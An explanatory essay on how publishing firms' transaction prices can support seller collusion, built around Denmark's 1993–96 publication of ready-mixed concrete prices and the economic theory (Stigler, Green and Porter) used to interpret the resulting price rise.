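# Price transparency and seller collusion: the Danish ready-mixed concrete case and the disclosure of contract awards

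## What is market transparency, and who uses the information?

Market transparency is the ease with which buyers and sellers can find out what is happening in a market, especially what sellers charge. Governments have mostly treated it as a good thing. Buyers who can compare prices can avoid an expensive seller, and sellers who know this have a reason to charge less. But sellers can also use published prices to see which rival has undercut them, and then retaliate. Publication may therefore lower prices or help keep them high, depending largely on whether buyers or sellers benefit more from the information.

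In the case economists still cite, Denmark's competition authority decided in October 1993 to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. It hoped that builders would shop around, but the published prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. According to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Danish policy at the time assumed that easier access to individual firms' prices always helps customers look for bargains. By then economists had been arguing for almost thirty years that it might have the opposite effect in markets with few sellers.

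### Three sellers and one discount

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to think about how the others will react to what it does. In such markets, the list price, which a seller posts publicly, often differs from the transaction price, which a buyer actually pays. The difference comes from secret discounts, known only to the seller and the buyer who gets them. If these discounts are large, someone who knows every list price may still have little idea what buyers pay.

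The OECD's *Price Transparency* (2001), a collection of papers from an intergovernmental meeting of competition officials, defines a market as more transparent the less time and money it takes to discover transaction prices. By that definition, a market rarely has one level of transparency, because the time and money needed differ for each buyer and seller.

Collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. It is explicit if they have an agreement and tacit if they don't. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) gives a simple example of tacit collusion between two firms. Each decides on its own to answer any price cut by the other with a bigger one. Once both know this, neither may see any gain in cutting first, so prices can stay high without the firms communicating.

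In an invented example, three firms, A, B and C, supply concrete to builders around one town. A cubic metre costs 70 to make and deliver. Each firm charges 100, sells 200 cubic metres a month and earns 6,000. Then C's sales manager quietly offers one of B's customers a price of 90 on an order of 100 cubic metres, while still charging C's other customers 100. C earns an extra 2,000 that month.

C's discount is a deviation, which means it undercuts the collusive price to win extra sales. How much C eventually loses by it depends on what A and B find out. B will notice the missing order, but builders often postpone projects, and even if B suspects a discount, it can't tell whether A or C gave it. The way sellers find out whether a rival has deviated is called monitoring.

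Suppose B does find out, and all three firms fight for customers until the price reaches 75. Each now earns 1,000 a month instead of 6,000. The 5,000 a month that C loses is its punishment, which here means what a deviating seller loses when its rivals respond. Punishment need not be deliberate. As Dorner points out, a rival that lowers its price after losing customers may just be doing what any competitor would do, although a seller can also punish on purpose, at some cost to itself, to deter the others.

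If a public body now starts publishing each firm's individual transaction prices every month, builders who have been paying 100 see the 90 and ask C for the same price. A and B see it too, and they no longer have to guess who took B's order. If the builders react faster, C's discount brings in more business than C's manager had planned for, and A and B have to compete for what is left. If A and B match the price before many builders have switched, the discount gains C very little. C's manager, knowing that the price will be published, may decide not to offer the discount at all, in which case every published price would be 100.

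### Why officials gave opposite advice

Consumer-protection agencies and antitrust authorities disagreed for a long time about market transparency. Consumer-protection agencies wanted prices to be public, and some people on that side wanted the state to pay for comparison services. Antitrust authorities, whose job includes breaking up collusion, distrusted almost any flow of information between competitors. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) try to reconcile the two views in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, and think both may well be on the right track.

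The consumer official is thinking of a buyer who is searching today. Prices differ between sellers and comparing them takes effort, so some buyers stay with an expensive seller without knowing of a cheaper one. If comparing prices were easier, sellers would have to compete for those buyers. This reasoning tends to assume that the sellers already know all about one another, in which case they learn nothing new from publication and only the buyers gain. Overgaard and Møllgaard remark that this assumption is sometimes "heroic", and much of the argument depends on it. It fails in the town above, where A and B did not know about the 90.

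Antitrust economists have in mind a market where the same few sellers compete month after month, so rivals can respond next month to a discount offered today. In such a market, sellers' ignorance of one another's prices helps competition because it lets a firm cut its price to one customer without starting a price war over all of them. The more often firms can do that, the harder it is to keep prices up.

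Both lines of thought go back to the economist George Stigler. His 1961 paper founded the study of buyers' search costs, and later writers cite his 1964 paper for the view that colluding sellers need to detect one another's price cuts.

The two sides were also partly talking about different information. Consumer groups meant shelf prices, product characteristics and warranty terms, which sellers give to the public. Antitrust officials meant rivals' individual prices, quantities, capacities and customer lists, which firms tend to share among themselves. It is consistent to want more of the first kind and less of the second. The transaction price of a named firm is a hard case because it belongs to both kinds.

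Market transparency has two sides. Buyer-side transparency is how easily buyers can learn and compare what different sellers charge. Seller-side transparency is how quickly and accurately sellers learn what their rivals charge. Without buyer-side transparency, every buyer knows only their own supplier. Each seller is then a small monopolist, and a discount wins hardly any new customers because other buyers don't hear of it. Without seller-side transparency, rivals never detect a discount, so they never respond to one. A seller tempted to deviate from a collusive price wants high buyer-side and low seller-side transparency, so that, as the OECD described it in 2001, key buyers learn of its discount at once and its rivals don't find out.

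A hypothetical case from the same OECD papers shows that the effect of publishing prices depends on what buyers and sellers already know. If an isolated town has only two petrol stations, facing each other across the street with no other station within 100 kilometres, they will probably end up charging about the same high price whether or not a rule makes them post it, since each can see the other's customers. If the town has twenty stations, an owner has reason enough to drive round and check the prices at the pumps, but most motorists don't. Posted prices would then give motorists information that the owners largely had already. The OECD's rule of thumb, drawn from cases like this, is that giving consumers information businesses already have should generally help competition, while transparency among businesses alone is more worrying.

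Møllgaard and Overgaard (2001) pointed out in *Market Transparency and Competition Policy* that even purely buyer-side transparency can either weaken or strengthen collusion. When buyers can compare prices easily, a firm that undercuts the collusive price wins more customers, so deviating is more profitable. But its rivals can win those customers back just as easily, so the punishment is also harsher. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger. In their 2007 chapter, Overgaard and Møllgaard report that policy writers mostly expect the stronger incentive to undercut to outweigh the harsher punishment, provided that sellers learn nothing new at the same time.

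Overgaard and Møllgaard describe the ideal as a market where buyers and potential entrants know every price and contract term, while existing sellers know nothing about each other's. They admit that this is largely a caricature. It is hard to change what one side of a market knows without also changing what the other side knows.

### What a disclosure policy can vary

A disclosure policy determines which prices or bids are published, to whom, when and in how much detail. It matters more because courts can do little about tacit collusion directly. American law forbids agreements between competitors, but Stephen Breyer, in a 1988 appeals case that Dorner quotes, saw no workable way to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Authorities can, however, decide what competitors get to see. Each part of a disclosure policy can favour one reader over the other,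 so describing the policy as simply "transparent" or "secret" is too crude.

Market transparency varies in who receives the information. A trade association can circulate figures only among its members, which informs sellers but not buyers. Publishing to buyers alone is much harder. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) notes that rivals can see information meant for consumers as soon as it is published. In its Norwegian example, three grocery groups used "price hunters" to collect one another's prices several times a day. The groups argued that these prices were publicly observable anyway. The Norwegian competition authority found that the practice still weakened the incentive to cut prices, because rivals could match any reduction within hours, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision. So even when any shopper can check a price, it may be that only the sellers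 track all the prices throughout the day.

In public contracts, losing bidders are a third audience, because they can more easily spot a corrupt award if the government publishes the details of competing bids. But publication also makes it easier for bidders who have secretly agreed on who should win to spot the one who broke the agreement. The OECD's 2001 papers call this a difficult trade-off, and suggest that where corruption is not the pressing concern, it may be wise to withhold the bids, or at least to publish them only well after the award.

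Disclosure policies also differ in how much detail they give. A policy can name each firm and its price, or publish only an average. If the public body in the concrete example had published only the average price of all the concrete sold in the town, C's discount would have lowered it from 100 to a little over 98. A and B would each know that another firm had cut its price, but neither could be sure it was C, so neither could target its response. With only two sellers, each could work out the other's price by removing its own sales from the average. The European Commission has in past cases wanted figures pooled from at least three or four firms, but officials now have less confidence in such thresholds. The OECD's 2026 note focuses on whether rivals can still work out what an individual firm did, however the data are labelled. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy*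 (2026), a submission to the same meeting, accepts that even aggregated figures may help sellers collude in a tight and stable oligopoly.

Price information also differs in the period it covers. Past and current prices are useful for monitoring because they record what a firm did, while planned prices can help firms arrive at a common price in the first place. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe how large American airlines, through a fare-publishing company they owned jointly, could announce a higher fare with a future starting date, wait to see whether the others followed, and withdraw or revise it before selling a single ticket. Buyers get little from such an announcement. If the seller cannot withdraw a planned price, however, customers can plan around it, and a seller who sets it too high risks losing business.

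The longer past prices take to appear, the longer a deviating seller keeps its extra customers before other sellers react. No fixed number of months makes a price harmless, though. The European Union counts information as historical if, for example, it is several times older than the usual length of a pricing cycle or contract in the industry. By that test, a three-month-old petrol price is historical, but a price of the same age under a yearly contract is still in force. Delay also hurts buyers, because an old price is a poor guide to where to buy now. Frequency matters too, because regular publication lets sellers keep checking on one another, which a single snapshot does not.

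Finally, somebody may or may not check the figures, and this matters a great deal to colluding sellers. If A, B and C merely report their own prices to one another, C will report 100, because a firm that has given a secret discount has a strong reason to lie about it. The others know that, so unchecked figures may be worth little to them. Buyers want accurate figures too, but Overgaard and Møllgaard observe that the ideal arrangement for sellers might be a government agency that requires firms to publish their actual transaction prices and can prosecute those that report falsely. The Danish authority took its concrete prices from invoices.

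## What happened when Denmark published concrete prices?

Denmark's competition authority published concrete prices because the Competition Act of 1990 aimed to promote competition "through the largest possible transparency". Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Konkurrencelov* (1989), the bill behind the Act, aimed to give producers and dealers, as well as consumers, easy access to information about prices and terms of business. Its drafters expected that the more transparent a market was, the less the state would have to intervene. That suited the government, which was trying to cut bureaucracy. It was abolishing the old Monopoly Control Authority and planned to run the new Competition Council with about fifty staff.

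The Council had few stronger tools. Danish law did not ban agreements between competitors outright. Under the bill, the Council first had to find that an agreement did harm, then try to end the harm through negotiation, and could order the firms to end the agreement only if the talks failed. Publishing prices was much simpler. The Council could do it without consulting the firms, on the grounds that the firms themselves announced their prices and discounts publicly, although this was not true of secret discounts.

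The drafters saw that publication could sometimes defeat the law's purpose, so they let the Council withhold information if, for instance, publishing it would help a firm fend off competition by some means other than efficiency. They meant such exceptions to be rare. According to Albaek and colleagues, the 1986 government report that led to the Act had a long chapter on the virtues of transparency but did not mention that it might do harm.

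### List prices and secret discounts

Ready-mixed concrete is cement, gravel, sand and water that a plant mixes and sends out wet by lorry. Unless the plant adds something to slow the hardening, the lorry has about two hours to deliver, so plants rarely sell to anyone more than about twenty miles away. Denmark had 115 plants, but a typical builder could buy from fewer than five.

Two companies, Unicon and 4K, had plants all over the country, and local firms owned the other plants. Unicon, whose owner was Denmark's only cement maker, had 37 per cent of the national market in 1987 and 43 per cent in 1989, mostly because it had bought the third-largest producer. 4K had 11 per cent in 1987. The industry was less competitive for any one builder than these national shares indicate. Within 20 kilometres of a plant, the largest firm had on average about 70 per cent of the market, and many such areas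 had only one seller.

The firms posted list prices that rarely changed, then gave individual customers confidential discounts of different sizes. In each region, Unicon's and 4K's list prices were almost identical and usually the highest, but these two firms also gave the largest discounts. In the figures the Council later published, discounts averaged 25–26 per cent of the list price for one grade of concrete and 27–31 per cent for another. The largest discounts around Aarhus reached 38 per cent.

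According to Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen's *Konkurrenceredegørelse 2004* (2004), a later review by the competition authority, the Council saw two dominant firms, rigid price lists and large hidden discounts that varied a great deal. It took these as signs of weak competition. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, who studied the episode afterwards, interpreted the same facts the opposite way. They saw secret discounts as a natural, and perhaps essential, part of competition between a few sellers.

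### What the Council published

In October 1993 the Council decided to collect invoices from 18 plants: seven in and around Copenhagen, six in the Aarhus region and five in northern Jutland. It chose two standard grades, one of 10 megapascals, strong enough for the foundations of a family house, and one of 25 megapascals, typically used for things like staircases. Concrete of a given grade is much the same whoever mixes it, so a builder could compare the prices directly.

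For each plant and grade, the Council published the list price, the average invoice price and the average of the five lowest invoice prices, all for a single month in each quarter. The last figure was probably the most useful to a rival that suspected discounting, because a few large discounts might hardly change a plant's average invoice price but would lower the average of its five lowest.

The Council published the figures in its official newsletter, usually about three months after the month they described. The January 1994 prices came out on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. The Council published seven sets, and the last, for November 1995, came out in April 1996. It then kept collecting prices from Unicon and 4K without publishing them, and formally ended publication in December 1996.

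The sellers probably could not have set up such a service themselves. Their trade association told Albaek and colleagues that it received no reports of its members' concrete prices. The three economists thought this was partly because members might report false prices and partly because the Council would probably have objected.

### The jump in prices

From January to October 1994, the average transaction price of the two grades, weighted by each plant's share of the sample's turnover, rose by 19 per cent. It then levelled off. Over the first three quarters of that year, Danish consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent and wholesale prices by 1.6 per cent, and the cost of building homes hardly changed.

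The 19 per cent figure mostly reflects prices in the Aarhus region, not the whole country. The region's six plants make up about 70 per cent of its weight, and prices rose much less in the other two regions. As a hypothetical example, if prices in the Aarhus region rose by 23 per cent, those six plants would account for about 16 of the 19 points, and the other twelve plants would have raised their prices by about 10 per cent on average.

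Albaek and colleagues therefore looked closely at the four plants that competed for customers in the city of Aarhus. Unicon and 4K each had a plant inside the city, about two kilometres apart. The other two plants were 25 kilometres to the south-west and 40 kilometres to the west. They treat the four as separate firms, but the two outlying plants had a common owner, so there were only three sellers. The Council's sample left out one other local competitor, but the four plants together still had nearly the whole market around the city.

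The economists left out two plants in the region. One was more than 60 kilometres away at the end of a peninsula. The other, in Randers, was no further from Aarhus than the western plant they kept, but it belonged to Unicon and was unlikely to compete hard with Unicon's plant in the city. Both exclusions seem reasonable, although with so few plants, the choice of which to include matters to the results.

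For the weaker grade, the lowest prices at the four plants barely moved between January and April 1994, and the average prices rose a little. Between April and July, prices jumped by 20–25 per cent, then stayed at roughly the new level for the rest of the period. Prices of the stronger grade followed much the same course.

The prices also moved closer together. In early 1994 the four plants' prices differed from their mean by up to 30 per cent. By the last reading, the differences had shrunk to about 2–4 per cent. The lowest prices at each plant had also moved up towards that plant's average, which means that the largest discounts had gone.

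The timing of the price rise fits the release dates fairly well. The January figures came out on 8 April, so sellers hadn't seen them when they priced the first orders that month, and some April invoices must have come from contracts signed earlier. By July, sellers had known their rivals' January prices for three months, and they got the April prices on 5 July. Any effect of publication on prices would therefore probably first show clearly in the July invoices. But the Council sampled only one month in three, so nobody can say whether prices jumped in May, June or July. They may have risen before the second release, in which case a single set of three-month-old prices was enough to raise them.

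### A building boom, full plants or dearer cement?

The obvious alternative explanation is higher demand for concrete, and demand did rise in 1994. Denmark's construction slump had bottomed out in the summer of 1993. Construction employment rose by 17.6 per cent between February and November 1994, although most of that was the usual seasonal increase, and the seasonally adjusted rise was 4.4 per cent. Concrete production was almost 20 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1993.

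However, more demand doesn't automatically let sellers charge more. If Unicon has idle lorries, it can take any customer whom 4K tries to overcharge, so 4K can raise its prices freely only when Unicon is fully booked. The argument from demand therefore depends largely on whether the plants were running out of capacity.

Producers seem to have been nowhere near full capacity. Production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when the industry made over 50 per cent more concrete than in 1994, it used only about 41 per cent of its mixing capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. If capacity stayed the same, the figures for 1994 would have been no more than about 27 and 41 per cent. Albaek and colleagues knew of no significant cut in mixing capacity since 1987, and they point out that a firm short of lorries could import some or borrow them from a quieter region. An annual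 average can hide some very busy weeks, but a few busy weeks wouldn't keep prices up for more than a year.

Aarhus might still have had its own building boom. *Supplementary Materials for Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) uses official figures to compare the floor area of new buildings started each quarter in Aarhus county and in the rest of Denmark. This floor area should track the demand for foundations quite closely.

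| Floor area started (thousand square metres) | January–March | April–June | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus county, 1993 | 98.3 | 115.5 | 17% |
| Aarhus county, 1994 | 110.0 | 134.9 | 23% |
| Aarhus county, 1995 | 133.1 | 178.6 | 34% |
| All Denmark, 1993 | 666.8 | 900.3 | 35% |
| All Denmark, 1994 | 667.8 | 1,166.6 | 75% |
| All Denmark, 1995 | 777.5 | 1,239.1 | 59% |

In the spring of 1994, when concrete prices jumped in Aarhus, new building rose by 23 per cent there, compared with 75 per cent nationally. Unemployment among construction workers fell by about 30 per cent in Aarhus and 28 per cent nationally. Neither measure of the construction recovery explains why concrete prices rose most in Aarhus.

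These figures also help test whether the price increase was seasonal. Building picks up every spring, and without prices from earlier years one can't check directly whether concrete prices usually rose then too. But concrete prices in Aarhus stayed roughly level throughout, even though new building there rose faster in the spring of 1995 than it had a year before and was about 40 per cent higher in 1995 as a whole than in 1994. A seasonal price increase should also have disappeared over the winter, and the observed increase didn't.

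Costs are an even weaker explanation for the rise. Wages and energy prices hardly changed between 1993 and 1994, and the price of cement, the most important ingredient, fell. The fall in cement prices is also evidence against strong demand as the cause. Denmark's only cement maker faced little competition from imports, so if strong demand had raised concrete prices by a fifth, that company could probably have charged more for cement as well.

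### Other regions and other grades

The remaining explanation is publication, which should have had the most effect where the Council's figures covered most of the sellers competing for the same customers. The three regions differed in that coverage.

Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the figures covered almost the whole market. This is what we would expect if publication raised prices by letting competing sellers watch one another. In Copenhagen, only about half the region's plants were in the sample, so a seller could check the prices of only some rivals. In northern Jutland, none of the sampled plants were very close neighbours, and some may have had no local rivals, which would have left them little use for distant plants' prices. Discounts in northern Jutland had been smaller from the start, which also suggests weaker competition.

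This is useful evidence, but it covers only three regions, and the explanation for their differences came after the prices were known. Aarhus also started with the largest discounts, so prices there had the most room to rise. If discounts had shrunk for some other reason, they would probably still have shrunk most in Aarhus.

The producers also made many grades of concrete whose prices the Council didn't publish, using the same cement and selling to many of the same builders. A boom or a cost increase should have raised the prices of both published and unpublished grades. But the average price of all Danish ready-mixed concrete did not rise with the prices of the two published grades. In an earlier version of their paper, Albaek and colleagues report that the prices of various unpublished grades moved in line with prices in general. That would make sense if sellers could keep prices up only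 where they could see what their rivals charged.

The average for all concrete covers the whole country, while the index of published prices mostly reflects Aarhus. In 1994, Aarhus county had about 12 per cent of Denmark's new building by floor area. If it bought about the same share of the concrete, a 25 per cent rise in every grade sold there would have raised the national average by only about 3 per cent. The national average is a good check for a national boom, but a change that happened only in Aarhus could easily fail to show up in it.

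### The missing prices from before 1994

The study has no prices from before January 1994. The Council had some, but refused to show them to the three economists because it had not collected them for publication. The study therefore has two readings from before the jump and five from after it, and there is no way to tell from these whether the first two were normal.

Sellers in Aarhus may have been in the middle of a price war at the start of 1994, fighting over the few orders there were. Construction had been in a long slump, which the supplement's figures suggest was a little deeper in Aarhus than elsewhere. A price war would explain the discounts of up to 38 per cent and the wide differences between plants. When a price war ends, prices jump and move closer together, even if costs haven't changed and sellers still have plenty of spare capacity. If a price war in Aarhus happened to end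 in the spring of 1994, the Council's figures could look just as they do.

It would be quite a coincidence if a price war had ended within about three months of the first publication. If there was a price war, the published prices may have helped to end it by showing each seller that the others had stopped undercutting. A few years of earlier prices would be much better evidence than this argument from timing.

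Albaek and colleagues acknowledge this gap and several others. They would also have liked to compare the three regions with places where the Council published nothing, but they didn't know whether such data existed. They had no data on individual firms' costs and capacities either, so they can't say how profitable the new prices were or whether the old ones covered costs.

The Council published invoice prices for two grades. A seller who wanted those prices to look high could have moved the discount elsewhere, such as to another grade on the same order or to a year-end bonus. Builders' total bills would then have risen by less than the published prices. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would not have shown up in the published figures.

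The other doubt is whether the sellers colluded. The three economists infer collusion from the behaviour of prices and have no direct evidence of the sellers' reasons. Sellers may have stopped giving large discounts because they expected rivals to respond, which would be tacit collusion, or because every other customer would now ask for the same discount. Either way, publication would have raised prices.

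Publication probably raised the price of the two grades around Aarhus. The ordinary explanations fit the evidence poorly, and prices jumped soon after sellers first saw one another's discounts. The study also cites American rail freight, where rates rose after a similar disclosure law. Collusion is a plausible reason for the Danish rise, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that publication mattered. The figures give little indication of how much Danish builders as a whole lost.

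### How Danish officials judged it

The Council had wanted customers to bargain prices down. It said it stopped publication in 1996 because transaction prices had risen instead. The gap between list prices and transaction prices had narrowed since January 1994, but this had been "brought about solely by an increase in the actual price". According to Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, the transaction prices of the two grades had risen by 14 and 25 per cent.

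In May 1997, parliament passed a new Competition Act that no longer mentioned transparency among its aims and banned anti-competitive agreements outright. The reform had started before concrete prices were published, so it did not begin as a response to their effects. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Konkurrencelov* (1997), the bill for the new Act, traces the reform to a debate in parliament in the first half of 1993. The ministry set up a committee that June, four months before the Council decided to publish any concrete prices.

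The bill barred the competition authorities from publishing business secrets of real economic importance to a firm, but it still let the consumer agency publish surveys of prices, discounts and bonuses for goods and services that were particularly important to consumers.

Later official accounts largely accept the economists' explanation. The 2004 review concluded that publication had "probably" raised prices considerably. Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen's *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019) goes a little further, repeating the argument that demand, capacity and costs can't explain the rise and concluding that the result was the opposite of the Act's purpose. It also presents the case as one in which firms learned about their rivals' future prices, although the Council published only past ones.

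The 2019 article bases its account on the 1997 paper, which the 2004 review also cites. Neither the article nor the review uses the pre-1994 prices that the Council had refused to share.

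## How can published prices hold up an agreement among sellers?

Colluding sellers all gain from a high price, but each would gain even more by secretly undercutting it while the others kept to it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, took the wish to collude for granted and asked how sellers could catch a cheat. He treated collusion largely as a problem of information because an agreement that nobody can police won't last, whether it is explicit or tacit.

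### Which discounts stay secret

Every discount carries a small risk for the seller, because the customer may tell others about it. By Stigler's calculation, if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller that gives a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of being found out at least once, and a seller that gives a thousand is practically certain to be. A careful seller will therefore save its discounts for a few large customers, and Stigler expected collusion to work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

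Even if no customer reveals a discount, rivals can still see who is getting the business. But customers change suppliers for many reasons, so a lost order is weak evidence of a discount. Stigler calculated how much a discounting seller could gain before its rivals had good statistical grounds for suspicion. With ten sellers and a hundred buyers, 90 per cent of whom normally stay with their supplier, the discounting seller could raise its sales by about half, or roughly five extra customers from its nine rivals combined. If the rivals pooled their records, the limit would fall to about 29 per cent, which is still a good reason to cheat.

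Stigler thought collusion would be especially difficult in construction, where the important buyers keep changing. An office building is a one-off job, so a supplier that loses the order has no history with that customer to compare the loss with. Danish concrete producers sold to builders, many of whom presumably bought again, but the projects differed in size and timing, so the producers could probably learn a lot from one another's invoices.

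### How long can a discount go unnoticed?

A simple model shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose n equal sellers share a monopoly profit of Π each period, so each earns Π/n. One of them undercuts the others slightly and takes the whole market. The others find out after T periods, and from then on everyone charges cost and earns nothing. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. If δ is 0.95, a profit of 100 next period is worth 95 now.

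A seller that never deviates earns, in today's money,

(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

A seller that deviates earns the whole of Π, but only for T periods:

Π × (1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = Π × (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as profitable as deviating if 1/n is no smaller than 1 − δ^T, or, rearranged,

δ^T ≥ (n − 1)/n.

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive this condition for n sellers with T = 1 and for two sellers with any T. It is also a special case of a formula in Overgaard and Møllgaard's chapter that allows for any level of profit before and after detection.

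With four sellers, collusion survives only if δ is at least 0.75 when detection takes one period, and at least about 0.93 when it takes four. More sellers or slower detection make collusion harder, as Stigler argued. The last column of the table gives the longest detection time, in years, at which collusion survives if δ is 0.95 a year.

| Equal sellers | Lowest δ, detection after 1 period | Lowest δ, detection after 4 periods | Longest detection time (years) if δ is 0.95 a year |
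|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

These detection times make it hard to explain the Danish price rise by faster detection alone. In this model, four sellers could go on colluding even if they took more than five years to notice that one of them had taken the whole market. The three sellers around Aarhus could have taken almost eight. The Competition Council published its figures about three months after the sales they described, much sooner than the sellers in the model needed.

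Making detection uncertain does little to prevent collusion either. In another version of Overgaard and Møllgaard's model, rivals discover a deviation only with some probability. For four equal sellers with the same yearly discount factor, a detection probability of about 1.3 per cent a month would be enough to sustain collusion.

Some of the model's assumptions make collusion look too easy. Sellers are rarely equal, and a small one has more to gain by deviating. If a seller with a tenth of the market could take all of it, it would be tempted once detection took a little over two years. Sellers may also doubt that the high profits will last, since a new competitor might arrive or demand might dry up. If they see a one-in-five chance of that each year, next year's profit is worth only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of this year's, and four equal sellers would stop colluding if detection took much more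 than a year. A delay of that length is still long, but far more plausible.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the deviating seller takes every customer, which its rivals would notice even without published prices. In practice, a secret discount wins only an occasional order. Rivals also lose orders when nobody has cheated, so they can't easily tell whether a discount caused the loss.

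### Lost orders and weak demand

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the sellers' problem to playing with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just have been unlucky. After 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation. A concrete producer would need a similarly long record to be sure that a rival was discounting, and by then the rival would have kept its extra customers for a long time.

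Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled collusion among firms that each choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. The firms settle on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then return to colluding.

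The firms in this model never cheat, but they still have price wars. When the price falls, each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that weak demand is the cause. It still joins the price war, because if low prices had no consequences, every firm would have a reason to overproduce next time. Price wars in such an industry are part of how collusion works, so an official who took one as proof of healthy competition could be wrong. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s was a good example. The figures they use to illustrate the model are close to Porter's estimates for that industry and imply about one price war a year, lasting some ten weeks.

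A simpler version, which Ivaldi and colleagues take from a textbook by Jean Tirole, lets us calculate how much profit the sellers lose because of this doubt. There are two firms, and each sees only its own price and sales. In some periods there is no demand, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no customers. Whenever a firm sells nothing, both firms set their prices equal to cost for a fixed number of periods.

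If demand disappears in one period out of five and δ is 0.9, a price war has to last two periods to deter cheating. The firms then spend two periods in every seven in a price war, although no firm has cheated, and their long-run profit is about a quarter lower than it would be if they could see each other's prices. If demand disappears more often, the wars have to last longer. Once it disappears in more than about 44 per cent of periods, even an endless price war doesn't deter cheating, and the firms can't collude.

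Reliable price figures would remove this doubt. If the two firms could check each other's prices after a bad period, they would start a price war only when one of them had cheated, so neither would cheat. Without price wars, the average price would rise even if the collusive price stayed the same. In Green and Porter's model, the firms can't single out a suspect, so everyone suffers in a price war. Figures that name individual sellers would let a firm see who gave the discount and go after that rival's customers instead.

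This explanation suits Danish concrete better than faster detection does, because orders depended on building projects that came and went. However, in Green and Porter's model all firms sell at one market price, even during a price war, while prices around Aarhus in early 1994 differed from their mean by up to 30 per cent. That looks more like many separate secret discounts than a general price war. Green and Porter also thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate on something as complicated as a trigger price and a price war of fixed length, and nobody has found one among the Danish producers.

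### A price to aim at

To collude, sellers need to know what the collusive price is as well as be able to police it. Overgaard and Møllgaard explain that when patient sellers compete repeatedly, almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels can be stable. If each seller has its own idea of the right price, one may think it is cooperating while the others think it is cheating. An explicit cartel can settle the price in a meeting, but sellers who collude tacitly need a figure they can all see. Last quarter's published prices could serve as that figure.

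The way prices around Aarhus converged fits this explanation. Unicon and 4K already knew each other's list prices, but their discounts were so large and varied that only the published invoice prices showed what each really charged. The plants' prices then converged at a higher level. Well-informed buyers would also have brought them together, but presumably towards the cheapest plant's price.

There is less research on whether published prices help sellers agree on a price than on whether they help sellers detect cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues find it intuitive that sellers who know little about prices will struggle to agree on one, but they know of little convincing work on the question. They add that where the product and the technology are standard, sellers may easily work out a good collusive price and still be unable to enforce it. Concrete of a given grade is highly standardized, which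 suggests that the Danish sellers lacked a way to check each other's prices more than they lacked a price to aim for.

### Customers who ask for the same discount

Publication can also raise prices when the sellers aren't colluding. In the earlier example of the town with three concrete firms, C earned an extra 2,000 by quietly offering one customer a price of 90 instead of 100. Suppose C's existing customers read about this price and insist on paying the same. C then loses 10 on each of the 200 cubic metres they buy, or 2,000 in all, which cancels its gain from the discount even before its rivals react.

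A published discount might also attract new customers, as the Council hoped, and with enough of them C would still gain from offering it. But if most builders stay with their usual plant, C will do better by refusing everyone a discount, and it can reach that conclusion without any agreement with A and B.

The largest Danish discounts disappeared. This would happen if customers started asking for one another's discounts, but also if sellers feared retaliation.

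Northern Jutland is a slightly better test. Even where a plant there had no local rivals to watch, its customers could read about other customers' discounts as easily as builders in Aarhus could, and the plant could safely refuse to give discounts. If comparison between customers had been the main cause, prices should have risen strongly there too, but they rose much less than around Aarhus. This supports the explanations that involve rivals, although discounts in northern Jutland were also smaller to begin with.

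The smaller rise in Copenhagen fits either explanation. The Council's sample left out some plants there, which made it harder for sellers to monitor one another. It also made refusing a discount riskier, because the customer could turn to a plant with unpublished prices. In Aarhus, sellers could check on nearly all their rivals, had a common price to aim for and faced customers who knew about one another's discounts. All three probably contributed to the rise there, but seven sets of prices are too few to show how much each contributed.

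### Why sellers might not trust their own trade association

A trade association could collect prices for its members, but a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, and Albaek and colleagues note that checking the reports would be costly. Pooling sales records, as in Stigler's example, has the same problem, because one of the firms in the pool may be the one cutting prices.

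Some colluding groups have audited their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance. A seller can disguise a price cut as better terms on something else, and if rivals confront it, it can blame a disobedient employee. In his view, there was ultimately no substitute for getting the transaction prices from the buyers.

Buyers, however, have reasons to lie or keep quiet. A buyer may invent a low offer to see whether another supplier will match it. A buyer with a real discount may mention it in the hope of getting more, but will soon stop if the discount disappears whenever it is mentioned. Stigler cites a government survey of American steel prices around 1940, in which one very large customer refused to reveal what it paid, to protect its suppliers.

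The Danish Council didn't share the sellers' or buyers' reasons to lie about prices, and it worked from invoices. But in 1994 it sampled only January, April, July and October, so a seller that noticed the pattern could have given its discounts in the other months. We don't know whether any did. If so, rivals were monitoring one another less closely, and builders were paying less, than the published figures suggest.

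### Conspiracies in the laboratory and the marketplace

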